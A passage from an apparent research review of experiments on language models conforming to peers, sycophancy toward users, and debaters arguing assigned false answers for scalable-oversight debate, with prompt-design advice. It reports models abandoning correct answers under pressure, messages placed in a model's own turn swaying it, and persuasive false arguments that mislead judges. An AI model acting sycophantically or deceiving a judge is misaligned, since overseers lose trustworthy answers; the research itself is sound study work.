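In the user's turn, the quality of the argument mattered. With named peers, strong arguments caused more than twice as many switches as weak ones. The true difference may be larger, because about 17% of the supposedly strong arguments supported the right answer by mistake, according to a check Kumarappan and Mujoo ran with another model. After they removed the questions with such arguments, the switching rate for named peers rose from 76% to 85%.

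However, when the arguments appeared in the model's own turns, nonsensical ones worked almost as well as persuasive ones, and in tool output they worked just as well. So although reasoning can persuade a model, a model may also change its answer for other reasons.

The placebo test by Bertalanič and Fortuna also shows whether a longer prompt alone pushes copies towards agreement. The next table gives the share of the ten copies that chose the most common answer on hard arithmetic.

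| Model | After private revision | After reading unrelated reasoning | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 71.4% | 83.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.5% | 40.1% | 67.6% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 55.2% | 48.7% | 42.3% |

Copies of Qwen and Llama moved toward a shared answer only when they received messages about the problem itself, and the extra agreement did not make them more accurate than revising privately did.

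With Ministral, by contrast, discussion made the copies agree less, and they abandoned right answers between rounds 70% of the time. Team accuracy was 48.3% after private revision but only 20.7% after discussion. With unrelated reasoning in place of discussion, it was 31.3%, so more than half of the loss occurred even without messages about the problem. The long prompts apparently disrupted Ministral's arithmetic. On multiple-choice questions, where the researchers also allowed longer responses, its copies abandoned right answers only 15% of the time. Accuracy can therefore fall during discussion for reasons unrelated to deference, and an organiser who looked only at accuracy might mistakenly try to reduce deference.

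### How sure the model was

Low confidence makes a model easier to sway, but models can also give up answers they are confident in. Early observations by Du and colleagues suggested that models mainly give way when they are unsure. However, Kumarappan and Mujoo used only questions that Llama answered correctly with a probability above 80%, and three unanimous peers still changed its answer on three-quarters of them.

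When a single user insisted on a wrong answer, how often Llama switched depended on the kind of question. It switched on 34% of biology questions, 44% of humanities questions and 66% of science questions that required calculation. On a small set of 32 questions in theoretical computer science, the rate was 78%. Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that a model can more easily check a claim against a fact it remembers than against an answer it has to work out. When three named peers argued for the wrong answer, the difference between humanities and calculation questions disappeared, and Llama switched on about 75% of both.

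A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to which of its answers an organiser should protect during discussion. In experiments by Du and colleagues, copies that gave conflicting facts all claimed high confidence. Bertalanič and Fortuna found extreme overconfidence in every configuration they tested, and discussion made stated confidence worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. They also listed each copy's peers in order of stated confidence, and the copies leaned towards the peer at the top. Agreement among copies that have answered independently is a better sign of what a model knows, and the organiser can measure it before the discussion begins.

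### Whether RLHF is to blame

If models have learned to please, they should sometimes endorse claims that they reject when asked neutrally. Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026), in *Too Polite to Disagree*, looked for this in six Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). They first asked each model multiple-choice questions with no opinion attached. Then a user claimed that a particular wrong answer was correct, and the model had to say whether the user was right. The researchers counted how often a model endorsed the user's answer after first choosing a different one.

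All six models then discussed the user's claim for five rounds, and accuracy tended to fall as the discussion went on. In another version, each model also received a label for every peer, from least to very sycophantic, based on how often that peer had sided with users against its own private answer. The labels raised the accuracy of the final majority by 10.5 percentage points and that of the smallest Llama by 22 points. They also did better than random labels, so the models made some use of the information.

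This experiment concerns sycophancy towards a user, which Kasprova and colleagues distinguish from conformity to peers. The user was always wrong, so anything that made the models more likely to reject the user's claim would raise their accuracy. If the user were right, the same labels might lower it. The results still show that models can end a discussion endorsing a claim they would reject on their own, and that an organiser who puts a user's opinion into the prompt risks this outcome. They do not show that RLHF taught the models to behave this way.

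Testing that requires comparing models before and after such training. A *base model* has only learned to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. Developers turn it into an assistant by instruction tuning and then RLHF. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared the base and tuned versions of four models on questions that each version answered correctly and with high confidence when alone. The table gives the share of those questions on which the model switched to its peers' wrong answer.

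| Model | Named peers: base | Named peers: tuned | Unlabelled peers: base | Unlabelled peers: tuned | Own turns: base | Own turns: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9% | 75.8% | 90.6% | 81.0% | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.2% | 87.2% | 73.5% | 56.8% | 96.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.5% | 15.2% | 50.0% | 24.5% | 56.9% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8% | 8.3% | 7.6% | 10.7% | 92.1% | 43.2% |

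The tuned versions could answer more of the questions correctly, so the figures for base and tuned models cover somewhat different questions. When Kumarappan and Mujoo used only questions that both versions could answer correctly, the base model switched at least as often in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The exceptions were Mistral with named peers and Mistral with the messages in its own turns. The paper's headline range of 44% to 98% describes only the tuned Llama; the lower figure comes from a lone user who insisted on a wrong answer, and the higher one from three peers whose messages arrived as tool output.

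The researchers also looked for where in the model the peers' messages take effect. Llama-3.1-8B processes text in 32 successive layers. The researchers ran the tuned version with and without the messages, then copied its internal state at one layer from the run without them into the run with them. Copying the state at layer 12 or earlier made no difference, but copying it at layer 18 or later restored about 97% of the lost probability of the right answer, so the messages took effect between those layers. The wrong answer overtook the right one at layer 17 or 18 in both the base and tuned versions of Llama, and at layer 10 in both versions of Gemma. This similarity between versions suggests that the tuned models inherited the behaviour from their base models.

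The 2023 suspicion about RLHF therefore fails as a general explanation of conformity. Models that have never undergone RLHF also conform, and in most of these comparisons full assistant training made models conform less. It can also make them conform more, as Mistral's response to named peers shows.

The comparison does not rule out RLHF as a cause, because the tuned models had gone through both instruction tuning and RLHF, and one stage may have reduced a tendency that the other increased. The result is therefore compatible with a formal analysis that Kumarappan and Mujoo cite, in which Itai Shapira and colleagues show how RLHF can amplify a sycophantic tendency already present in a base model.

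A base model that "gives way" may just be continuing the text plausibly. If three speakers in the text have said the answer is A, and the text then reads "The correct answer is (", A is a natural continuation even if the model would otherwise have chosen D. A tuned model might produce the same letter for a different reason, because it has learned to defer. The matching layers are evidence against such a difference, but they do not rule it out.

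The results are less clear when the prompt does not force the model to name a letter. With four wrong peers, the researchers' estimate of how often the tuned Llama switched fell from 80% to 68%. When they recalibrated the measurement on a larger set of questions, the estimate fell to 49%, but the recalibrated measurement also showed switching on 39% of the questions when every peer was right. They attribute this to a mismatch between the larger set and the test questions. These results leave considerable doubt about how often the model would switch if it could write out its reasoning first, as models in real discussions usually do.

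The models were also small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5 was not among them, so Du and colleagues may have been right about the model they used. These four pairs don't show whether training has made conformity better or worse in large recent models.

### What this means for remedies

Models abandoned right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often, when a prompt from Wynn and colleagues promised a fixed payoff for each right answer and instructed the model to maximise its total. If models agree in order to please, telling them that only correctness counts might have helped. Other general instructions have had more effect. The "additional advice" wording helped GPT-3.5, and *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) used prompts to set agreeableness at eight levels.

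A more specific warning worked better in one setting. Kumarappan and Mujoo told Llama to be sceptical of claims about what other models had said and to verify them, which reduced switching in response to three named peers from 76% to 11%. The warning helped much less against a bare assertion of the wrong answer that mentioned no other models, reducing switching only from 64% to 50%. It had almost no effect when the prompt did not force the model to name a letter.

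A peer who defended the right answer helped wherever the messages appeared. With one such peer among three, switching fell from 98% to 25% when the messages appeared in Llama's own turns, and from 98% to 44% when they came from a tool. Llama already knew the answers to all these questions, so the peer only had to help it keep them. Persuading a model to abandon a wrong answer is harder. In the earlier experiments with GPT-4o, one correct peer seldom succeeded against three wrong ones.

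An organiser who does not know the right answer cannot recruit a correct dissenter, but can assign a model to each plausible answer and forbid the models to switch. The right answer then has a defender if it is among those assigned. However, a model may not defend its assigned answer well if it believes another one.

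## How models argue for answers they take to be false

A shop cuts the price of an £80 coat by 25% and later raises the new price by 25%. The coat now costs £75, because the cut took off £20 and the rise added only a quarter of £60, which is £15. Suppose an organiser tells one debater to defend £75 and another copy of the same model to defend £80. Without an assigned side, both copies would answer £75. The copy defending £80 can let its side down in four ways:

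- *Refusal*: the debater writes that the answer is £75 and that it cannot make a case for £80.
- *Open concession*: the debater begins a case for £80, reads its opponent's calculation and writes that the opponent is right.
- *Reinterpretation*: the debater swaps the assigned claim for one that is nearly true. It writes that £80 is right in the sense that the price ends up close to where it started, although the question asked for the exact price.
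- *Weak advocacy*: the debater argues for £80 to the end and admits no doubt. It writes that a cut and a rise of the same percentage cancel out, repeats this in every round and never answers the opponent's figure of £15. A stronger advocate might have insisted that shops calculate percentages from the price on the label, which would make the rise £20.

A debater can also make a self-defeating argument, in which it presents a full case and then undermines it. For example, it might write that a quarter of £60 is £20, add that to £60 to get £80, and then remark that £20 is a little too high.

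A reader of the transcript can easily spot a refusal or an open concession. To notice a reinterpretation, the reader has to compare the claim in the last speech with the assigned one. Weak advocacy is harder to detect. An organiser can compare the model's case for £80 with its case for £75, but £75 would be easier to defend even if the model tried equally hard on both. The same difficulty affects most of the evidence on weak advocacy.

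When one side argues badly, a debate can shift its reader's opinion more. *Bias in the Mirror* (Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, 2025) reports an experiment in which two copies of a model argued opposite sides of a question, and a third copy rated its agreement from −10 to 10 before and after reading the debate. In some debates, the researchers told the copy defending the model's original opinion to argue badly, with hesitation, vagueness or faulty logic. This raised the average change in the third copy's rating from 1.9 to 4.8 points for Mistral Large and from 2.5 to 3.4 for GPT-4, but made almost no difference for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Because these debaters were told to argue badly, the experiment does not show how often models do so unprompted.

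### Concessions in mathematics and in stories

Khan and colleagues tried other question sets before they settled on science-fiction stories, including MMLU, which contains multiple-choice questions from school and university subjects, and AQuA, which contains algebra problems. Debaters assigned the wrong answer would often concede, or write a faulty solution that led to that answer and then acknowledge its errors. The researchers did not find this surprising, since RLHF promotes honesty. They tried to prevent it by rewording the prompts, but failed. They predicted better results from "helpful-only" models, which developers train to follow instructions without also training them to be honest and harmless.

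Debaters rarely conceded on story questions. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the length of the stories, which gives a debater plenty of quotations that make the wrong answer look right. Using the best distractor as the wrong answer also helped keep concessions rare. An algebra problem offers much less material for defending a wrong answer, because it can be very hard to write a convincing proof of a false result.

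Arguing for a wrong answer may also require more falsehood in arithmetic questions than in questions about a story. In the debate about Teena and Eddie, the debater with the wrong answer could mislead the judge with a genuine quotation. A calculation that ends at £80 has to contain a false step or a strained reading of the question. If training has taught a model to avoid false statements, the model should have less difficulty defending the wrong answer about the story.

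The debaters probably knew which answers about the stories were false, since a model judge that could also read the text rarely chose wrongly. Knowing that an answer is false is therefore not enough to make a model concede.

Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters built from four models, and gave each debater separate Elo ratings for defending right and wrong answers. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended right answers, and the advantage was larger for the better debaters. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that debate favours the truth, but it does not show that models tried less hard when defending wrong answers, because the stories they debated may contain better evidence for the right ones.

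Consultancy provides some evidence that models can argue for false answers better than they usually do. Khan and colleagues had consultants write several drafts of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive one. As the number of drafts rose, consultants with wrong answers gained more than consultants with right ones. This may be partly because consultants with right answers had less room to improve, if the judge already believed them more often.

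A poor argument is not a reliable sign that a model disbelieves the answer it is defending. Khan and colleagues examined the debates that human judges got wrong and traced two-thirds of the errors to poor quotations from the debater arguing for the right answer.

### An experiment that measured beliefs

In their 2025 experiment, Carro and colleagues used questions without an answer key and compared the debaters' success with their prior beliefs. Of the 300 initial questions, 250 described a situation, usually a moral dilemma, and 50 asked for an opinion. In one dilemma, a scientist realises that the military will probably use an invention for mass destruction and must decide whether to keep working on it. One opinion question was whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

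The debaters were o3 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. Each had to take a clear position in at most 50 words. Carro and colleagues treated each model's most common answer as its belief, and kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its answer when the question was reworded.

To check how stable the answers were, they put each question to each model six times and calculated the entropy of the replies,

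H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of replies of type *i*: one position, the other position, or a refusal to choose. H is 0 if all the replies agree and about 1.10 if they divide equally among the three types. The averages ranged from 0.011 for Claude to 0.021 for o3. GPT-4o's least stable question had an entropy of 0.45, which corresponds to five replies of one type and one of another. Stable replies are not the same as a belief, however, and Carro and colleagues describe their method as relatively weak.

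Before each sequential debate and each consultancy, a model chose which side to defend. The prompt told it to win over the judge, and described a judge likely to disagree with the model's answer. For example, a model that had put duty first faced a vindictive judge who was inclined towards vigilante justice. The models rarely abandoned their measured beliefs when the prompt did not describe the judge, but all four did so much more often when it included the description. Claude and Gemini did so more often in consultancy, and the two OpenAI models more often in debate. Organisers therefore cannot treat a debater's choice of side as evidence of its belief if the debater knows what the judge is likely to think.

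The description was a fiction. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged every debate under instructions to be objective.

All six possible pairs of models debated every question. Each debater wrote three speeches of about 200 words. Its prompt included the instruction that it was "not allowed to concede or abandon your stance", so the experiment is mainly a test of weak advocacy. The simultaneous debates followed the pattern of those by Khan and colleagues, with each pair swapping sides. The judge read each of these debates twice, with the speeches in opposite orders. In the sequential debates, the second debater could read the first one's speech before replying, and also spoke last.

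| Debater | Elo rating, simultaneous | Elo rating, sequential |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | +110.7 | +107.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +12.9 | +6.0 |
| GPT-4o | −35.3 | −59.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −88.3 | −53.8 |

These ratings combine debates in which a model argued for its belief with debates in which it argued against it. When Carro and colleagues separated the two, all four models had higher ratings for the side they believed, in both simultaneous and sequential debates. In the sequential debates, the difference was fairly small for o3 and Gemini and larger for Claude and GPT-4o. When each argued for its own beliefs, Claude was rated almost level with o3, so Claude's lower overall rating came mostly from the debates in which it argued against its beliefs. The difference did not depend only on skill, since it was small for both the strongest debater and one of the weakest.

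The models also won more consultancies when they argued for what they believed, whether they had chosen the side or been assigned it. The effect was largest for o3, although its difference in sequential debate was small.

Speaking second was another advantage. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, and the second debater won significantly more than half of them in five of the six pairings, all except o3 against Gemini. A comparison of believed and disbelieved sides could therefore mislead if one side spoke second more often.

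Carro and colleagues asked GPT-5-chat to compare pairs of arguments that a single model had written for opposite sides of a question. They did not tell GPT-5-chat which side the model believed. For each pair, it judged which argument was more relevant, which was clearer, which had better evidence and which attacked the opponent less.

GPT-5-chat tended to prefer arguments that models wrote against their own beliefs. It judged these arguments clearer and more relevant for all four models, and tended to judge them better supported. Models attacked their opponents slightly more when arguing against their beliefs. In one set of comparisons, GPT-5-chat picked the argument against belief as the less aggressive one 46% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

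### Why the better-rated arguments lost

Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort. People who lie often tell longer and more elaborate stories, and a reader may mistake elaboration for quality. They doubt how far this applies to language models, which work very differently from human minds. The limit of about 200 words per speech also left little room for longer arguments, although a debater could still fit in more examples.

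A simpler explanation is that the two assessors answered different questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to decide which position was right, while GPT-5-chat had to decide which argument was clearer or more relevant. In one of the dilemmas, a judge is offered a large bribe to let a guilty defendant go. A debater could write a clear and relevant case for taking the bribe, with several examples, and still persuade no one.

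The verdicts support this explanation. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, tended to choose the same side of a question whichever model defended it. Its verdicts agreed 84.5% of the time in simultaneous debates, 85.9% in sequential debates and 77.7% in consultancy. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. The debaters may have shared many of those beliefs, since all four put the same moral norms first in the dilemmas and few assistants would recommend taking a bribe. If so, the judge would often have already favoured the side that a debater believed.

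A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a debater's score on one side of a question is

score = skill + ease + b,

where *ease* is how readily this judge accepts that side, and *b* is the extra persuasiveness that comes from believing it. If one model argues both sides, its skill cancels out, and the difference between its scores is

(ease of the believed side − ease of the other side) + b.

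The difference in ease would average out over many questions only if models believed the harder side as often as the easier one. If debaters and judge share most of their moral views, it will not, and believed sides will win more often even if *b* is zero. Having each model argue both sides makes the comparison between models fair but does not solve this problem.

Questions on which two models disagree would allow a better test. Suppose model A believes X and model B believes Y. Both argue each side in turn, against the same opponent and before the same judge. A's lead over B is

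skill of A − skill of B + b

when they defend X, and

skill of A − skill of B − b

when they defend Y. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 2b, with no trace of which side was easier. The subtraction assumes that both models gain equally from believing their side, but it would still be a great improvement on comparing one model's two sides.

The invented descriptions of the judge may also have affected the sequential debates and consultancies. The prompts told debaters to persuade a judge whose views conflicted with the beliefs of the model that chose its side. If that model argued against its own belief, it may have written for a judge it expected to agree. A speech written to appeal to a supporter of vigilante justice could sound unconvincing to an objective judge, however much effort went into it.

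The quality ratings also have two weaknesses. GPT-5-chat compared speeches for opposite sides of a question, so its ratings may partly reflect the sides rather than the skill of the writing. It also read individual speeches outside their debates, so it could not see how well each one answered the opponent. But if the ratings are roughly right, they are evidence against weak advocacy, because they suggest that models wrote at least as carefully for the side they rejected. The experiment shows that models won more often before this judge when they argued for their beliefs, but it does not show that they argued less well for the other side.

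### Models that do defend their side

Other experiments suggest that models are often willing and able advocates, at least on contested questions. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to predict sycophancy from a model's internal activity, using 7,161 debatable questions and two Qwen models. The prompt assigned the "yes" side of each question, and after the model's opening argument, a simulated user repeated the same message of disagreement up to four times. The researchers dropped conversations in which the model failed to defend its side at the outset, which made up fewer than 1% of the total. One claim a model would not defend was that astrology has real effects on humans.

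That low rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. Ustaomeroglu and Qu had asked another model to write questions on which reasonable people disagree, and then to remove those that were too one-sided. They also removed topics on which they believed assistants consistently refuse to argue for either side, including abortion, the death penalty and gun control. An opening defence failed on astrology, which is close to the kind of one-sided topic they meant to exclude. Their result therefore gives little evidence of how often a model would refuse to defend a claim it considers plainly false.

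Some models gave up their side later. In one conversation, a model had to argue that nations should put space colonisation ahead of deep-sea exploration. It did so for four replies, but in the fifth it argued that exploring the oceans was more urgent. The user had offered no new evidence and had only repeated the same sentence of disagreement.

A debater that changes sides in this way after several rounds may be yielding to repeated disagreement rather than honestly admitting what it believes. In the same study, Ustaomeroglu and Qu also had users ask questions that contained a false assumption, such as that swimming after a meal causes dangerous cramps, and then dispute the model's correction. The smaller Qwen model endorsed the false assumption at some point in 3,160 of 6,914 conversations, yet when the researchers asked it separately which statement was true, it chose correctly for 97%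 of the assumptions it had endorsed. A refusal in the opening speech, before anyone has disagreed, is better evidence that the model objects to the claim itself.

Debaters usually expect to win. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) held 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. Each debater privately estimated its chance of winning after each of its three speeches. The average estimate was 72.9% after the opening speech and 83.3% after the last. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final estimates were at least 75%, although only one side could win. Even models that debated a copy of themselves and were told their chance was 50% raised their estimate to 57.1% by the end.

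If models often recognised that they had the worse side of a policy motion, one debater in many of these pairs should have expected to lose. But the estimates measure whether a debater expects to win, not what it believes, and a barrister can expect to win a case while doubting the client's story. Models also tend to overstate their confidence in other settings, so asking a debater how well it is doing is unlikely to reveal weak advocacy.

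Comparisons with skilled people provide stronger evidence of ability. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each debate without knowing which side was the model. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth among the 21 debaters. It generally scored higher than its human opponents on clarity, confidence and other aspects of presentation, and about the same on most aspects of substance, such as evidence and originality. An overall win rate can still hide a difference between sides the model takes to be true and sides it takes to be false. If half the debates fell into each group, winning 60% of the first and 42% of the second would also give an overall rate of about 51%.

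*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several recent models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Each persuader had a text conversation with a member of the public about a British policy. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale of agreement, although the debaters had chosen the policies and researched them in advance. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

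Much of this advantage came from how much the models wrote. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as elite debaters who had received extra coaching. This is the more useful comparison because most assigned-side debates limit the length of speeches.

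The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. A persuasive case for an assigned policy is therefore poor evidence that the case is true or that the model believes it. These conversations had no opposing advocate, which makes them closer to consultancy than to debate. The models seldom had to defend a hopeless position, because the debaters had chosen policies they expected to argue well.

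### Is disbelief the cause?

The evidence does not clearly show that models argue badly only for claims they take to be false, so organisers may not be able to avoid the problem by choosing questions on which a model has no firm view.

| Assigned side | Does the model reject it? | Can the model support it without false statements? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to an algebra or exam question | Usually | Seldom | Frequent concessions |
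| Wrong answer about a story | Usually | Often, with real quotations | Rare concessions, but less persuasive than the right answer |
| Rejected side of a moral dilemma | Yes, as measured | Often | Fewer wins, but better-rated arguments |
| One side of a contested policy | Unknown | Yes | Strong cases, which some models abandon under repeated disagreement |

The story debates show that disbelief alone does not make a model concede. Models can also fail to argue for a side without believing it is false. Some decline to argue for either side of the abortion debate, though they cannot consider both sides false, and repeated disagreement can lead a model to abandon a side it has no evident reason to reject.

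Open concession seems to depend more on whether the model can build a respectable case without saying anything false than on what it believes. The comparison is rough, because the question sets also differ in subject, length and difficulty, and the models come from different years. An experimenter could test this explanation directly by giving some algebra debaters a plausible but flawed proof of the wrong answer, and by removing the passages that support the wrong answer from some stories. If the available material matters more than belief, models should concede less often in the algebra debates and more often in the story debates.

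It remains unclear whether disbelief causes weak advocacy. The two experiments that found a disadvantage for the side the model rejected, one using stories and the other moral dilemmas, did not rule out that this side was simply harder to defend.

### What developers ask of their models

Arguing for an assigned answer need not conflict with honesty, since a barrister or a school debater does not lie by presenting one side. Anthropic makes a similar distinction for its Claude models. In *Claude's Constitution*, which they describe as crucial to Claude's training, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behaviour that the company intends Claude to have. Anthropic calls statements that a speaker makes as part of a role "performative assertions", whereas a sincere assertion presents a claim as the speaker's own view. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's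 Ethical Framework*, gives playing devil's advocate as an example of performative assertion. On this distinction, a debater can argue that the answer is £80 without dishonesty, provided the judge knows that the organiser assigned the sides.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its published rules for its models, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* names five values behind the new version, including faithfulness to human intent and honesty. An organiser who assigns a model the answer £80 intends it to make the best case for that answer. The model can do so honestly if it treats its speech as a performance, but the two values conflict if it treats the speech as a statement of its own view. Conceding is one way to resolve that conflict.

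Both documents are more recent than the debaters that Khan et al. and Carro et al. tested, so those experiments cannot show whether the current rules have made concessions rarer. Treating advocacy as a performance also leaves open how far an advocate may go. A debater who selects real quotations to support a wrong answer is playing a familiar role, but one who writes that a quarter of £60 is £20 makes a false statement that a judge who cannot do the sum might believe. An organiser who assigns wrong answers in mathematics will often be asking for such false statements.

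## Choosing questions, prompts and turn order so that each model keeps to its side

An organiser who uses ready-made models can choose the question, the sides, the prompts and the speaking order, but not the models' beliefs. Khan and colleagues give the most detailed advice on these choices, having tried several question sets and many prompts before settling on the story debates. They used models from 2023, and some later results conflict with their advice.

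### Questions with evidence for both answers

Khan and colleagues recommend questions for which a debater can find real evidence for the wrong answer. They took theirs from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions with four possible answers each. They kept a question only if every reader with unlimited time had answered it correctly and found it clear, while fewer than half of the readers who saw the text for 45 seconds had answered it correctly. This selected questions that have a right answer but are hard to answer from a quick look at the text. Each debate then set the right answer against the best distractor.

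*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by contrast, used a randomly chosen wrong answer for each multiple-choice question, so some debaters may have had few plausible arguments to make. An organiser without an answer key can put the question to several models without assigning sides, then hold the debate between the two most common answers, so that each side defends an answer that at least one model found plausible.

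The judge also needs a way to check the evidence. Khan and colleagues warn that without their program for verifying quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which it was right, and a judge who had not read the story could not tell. They expect debates in other fields to need their own checks, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics.

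Debaters have to know enough about a question to argue it. When Khan and colleagues tried GPQA, a set of science questions written by specialists, GPT-4 lacked the knowledge to build a persuasive case, and its debates did not help the judge. On ten easier question sets, with GPT-4 as both debater and judge and no private information for either role, debate beat asking the model directly on only one set. Newer models know far more science, so they may be able to debate questions that GPT-4 could not. But a judge who can already answer the question can ignore the debaters, and then even a one-sided debate will seem to work.

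### Who picks the side

In the open debate of *On scalable oversight*, one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and the other has to oppose it. The researchers reused their debates with assigned sides for this. They asked the debaters' model each question directly, then labelled the debater whose assigned answer matched the model's as the one that had "chosen" it. The judge therefore had no sign of which debater was defending the model's own answer.

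Open debate of this sort still requires one side to argue for a rejected answer, because the opponent is a copy of the same model and always gets the answer that the model did not choose. How often the rejected answer is right depends on the model's accuracy. If the model answers most questions correctly, the opponent will usually be attacking a correct answer, and will sometimes persuade the judge to reject it.

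Suppose the model picks the right answer on a share *p* of questions. Compared with hearing the model alone, hearing an opponent as well costs the judge *c* percentage points of accuracy when the model was right, and gains *g* points when it was wrong. The overall change is

(1 − p)g − pc,

so the opponent improves overall accuracy only if g/c is greater than p/(1 − p). The table applies this to the shares that *On scalable oversight* reports.

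| Type of question | Model picked the right answer | Points gained per point lost, to break even |
|---|---|---|
| About a text that the judge cannot read | 88% | 7.3 |
| No hidden text (mathematics, science, logic) | 84% | 5.3 |
| About an image | 71% | 2.4 |

Adding an opponent did not meet this standard. On questions about a hidden text, judges were less accurate overall in open debate than in open consultancy. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well in both, and weaker judges did worse in debate. Debate did help catch wrong choices, so someone who mainly fears a confident wrong answer may accept a few more mistakes elsewhere.

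Letting models choose their sides freely would cause two more problems. Both debaters might choose the same answer, and models choose differently when they have information about the judge's likely view. Assigning the sides avoids both problems. If two different models already disagree, the organiser can assign each the answer it holds, so that neither has to argue against its belief. The organiser still needs to rerun the debate with the sides swapped, because otherwise a win might only show which model argues better.

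### What to put in the prompt

Khan and colleagues warn against choosing prompts by judge accuracy. Debaters with the wrong answer concede far more often than debaters with the right one, and each concession shows the judge which answer to pick. If the wrong side always conceded, the judge would always be right, but the debate would have tested nothing. The researchers therefore compared prompts by the debaters' Elo ratings. Every debater argues both sides, so a prompt that makes it concede lowers its rating.

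They held separate tournaments for Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, each with four versions of the prompt and 291 questions. The plainest version described the debate, and the others added three things to it step by step:

- *A private space to think before each speech.* This helped both models, and it was the most useful addition for GPT-4-Turbo.
- *A reply in which the debater confirms its side.* This clearly helped Claude 2.1, because it conceded less.
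- *A description of how the judge would assess the speeches.* This helped Claude 2.1 slightly and GPT-4-Turbo not at all.

The prompt gives the question and both answers and asks the debater to restate its position. The researchers wrote the confirming reply themselves and placed it in the model's own turn, so that the debater appeared to have already promised to argue for one answer and against the other. The experiments by Kumarappan and Mujoo offer a possible reason this works, since messages in Llama's own turns influenced it much more than the same messages from a user.

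The debater received different instructions for its private thinking in each round. Before the opening speech, it had to consider what a judge who had not read the story would need to know. Before the second, it listed the biggest flaws in its opponent's argument, and before the third, it listed the opponent's criticisms and prepared an answer. Without such instructions, debaters often repeated themselves or added to their own case instead of addressing their opponent's. The instructions reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had not responded adequately to its opponent.

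Consultants had no opponent to answer, so they instead had to begin their thinking by stating their position in their own words and reminding themselves not to concede.

A plain ban on conceding is worth including but isn't enough. Debaters often conceded even when explicitly instructed not to, and small changes of wording had unexpected effects. When Khan and colleagues reworded a small part of the consultants' prompt, the consultants conceded on an extra 3% of all questions. Some changes that helped Claude models did not help GPT models, so the researchers ended up testing every change on both.

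A spot check can easily miss an effect of that size. If a new wording causes a concession in 3% of transcripts, someone who reads 20 of them has a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of seeing none, and would need to read about 100 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Khan and colleagues also noticed subtler faults, such as debaters quoting the same passage again and again, by reading transcripts as a judge would, without knowing the right answer.

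Organisers can also ask for several drafts of each speech and have another model pick the most persuasive. Khan and colleagues found that the picker's ratings varied much more among drafts for the wrong answer than among drafts for the right one, so there were more poor drafts to discard on that side. The judges in *On scalable oversight* were no more accurate when the debaters chose from four drafts than when they wrote one. The advocacy may still have improved, because better speeches on both sides could leave the judges' accuracy unchanged.

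### Why both sides should get the same wording

Khan and colleagues tried telling the debater with the wrong answer that it was wrong, and gave it some advice on being convincing anyway. The judge became more accurate, which they found was because debaters were usually admitting that they were defending the incorrect answer.

They attribute this to RLHF. A debater that is told only which answer to defend may be unsure whether it is false, or may find an honest case for it. Neither is possible if the prompt states that the answer is false, and a model trained to be honest is then being asked to deceive someone. Giving the debaters different prompts can also make their styles differ, and a judge could learn to recognise the wrong side by its style without weighing any arguments. In practice, an organiser who needs a debate will not know which answer is false, and so will not know which debater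 to warn.

A prompt that is the same for both sides can give them some licence to argue for an answer they may not believe. The consultants' prompt made winning the primary objective, "not absolute honesty", whichever answer they had. An organiser could also tell both debaters that the judge knows the sides were assigned in advance, which would make it easier to treat a speech as a performance. This idea is drawn from the developers' own rules on honesty and needs testing before anyone relies on it.

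Khan and colleagues could not stop self-defeating arguments in mathematics by changing the prompt, but a 2024 student project almost eliminated them from GPT-4's answers to a small set of abstract algebra questions. The project's prompts stated that the answer was incorrect, asked GPT-4 what mistakes could have led to it, and then instructed it to write one such mistaken solution as a confident student would.

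This seems to contradict the advice against telling a model that its answer is wrong, but the difference may lie in the task. Explaining how a student might go wrong is an ordinary teaching exercise, and GPT-4 could do it without trying to convince anyone. The project also produced single solutions, with no opponent to point out the mistake and no second speech in which to admit it. An organiser could use the method to supply material for a debate, but would have to treat each answer as mistaken in turn, since singling one out would require the answer key.

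### A line of reasoning for each side

A debater can obey a ban on conceding and still abandon its side by repeating its assigned answer but giving the words its opponent's meaning. To prevent this, Carro and colleagues required each debater in their 2026 experiment to defend a specific statement and to reason from a broader belief that supported it.

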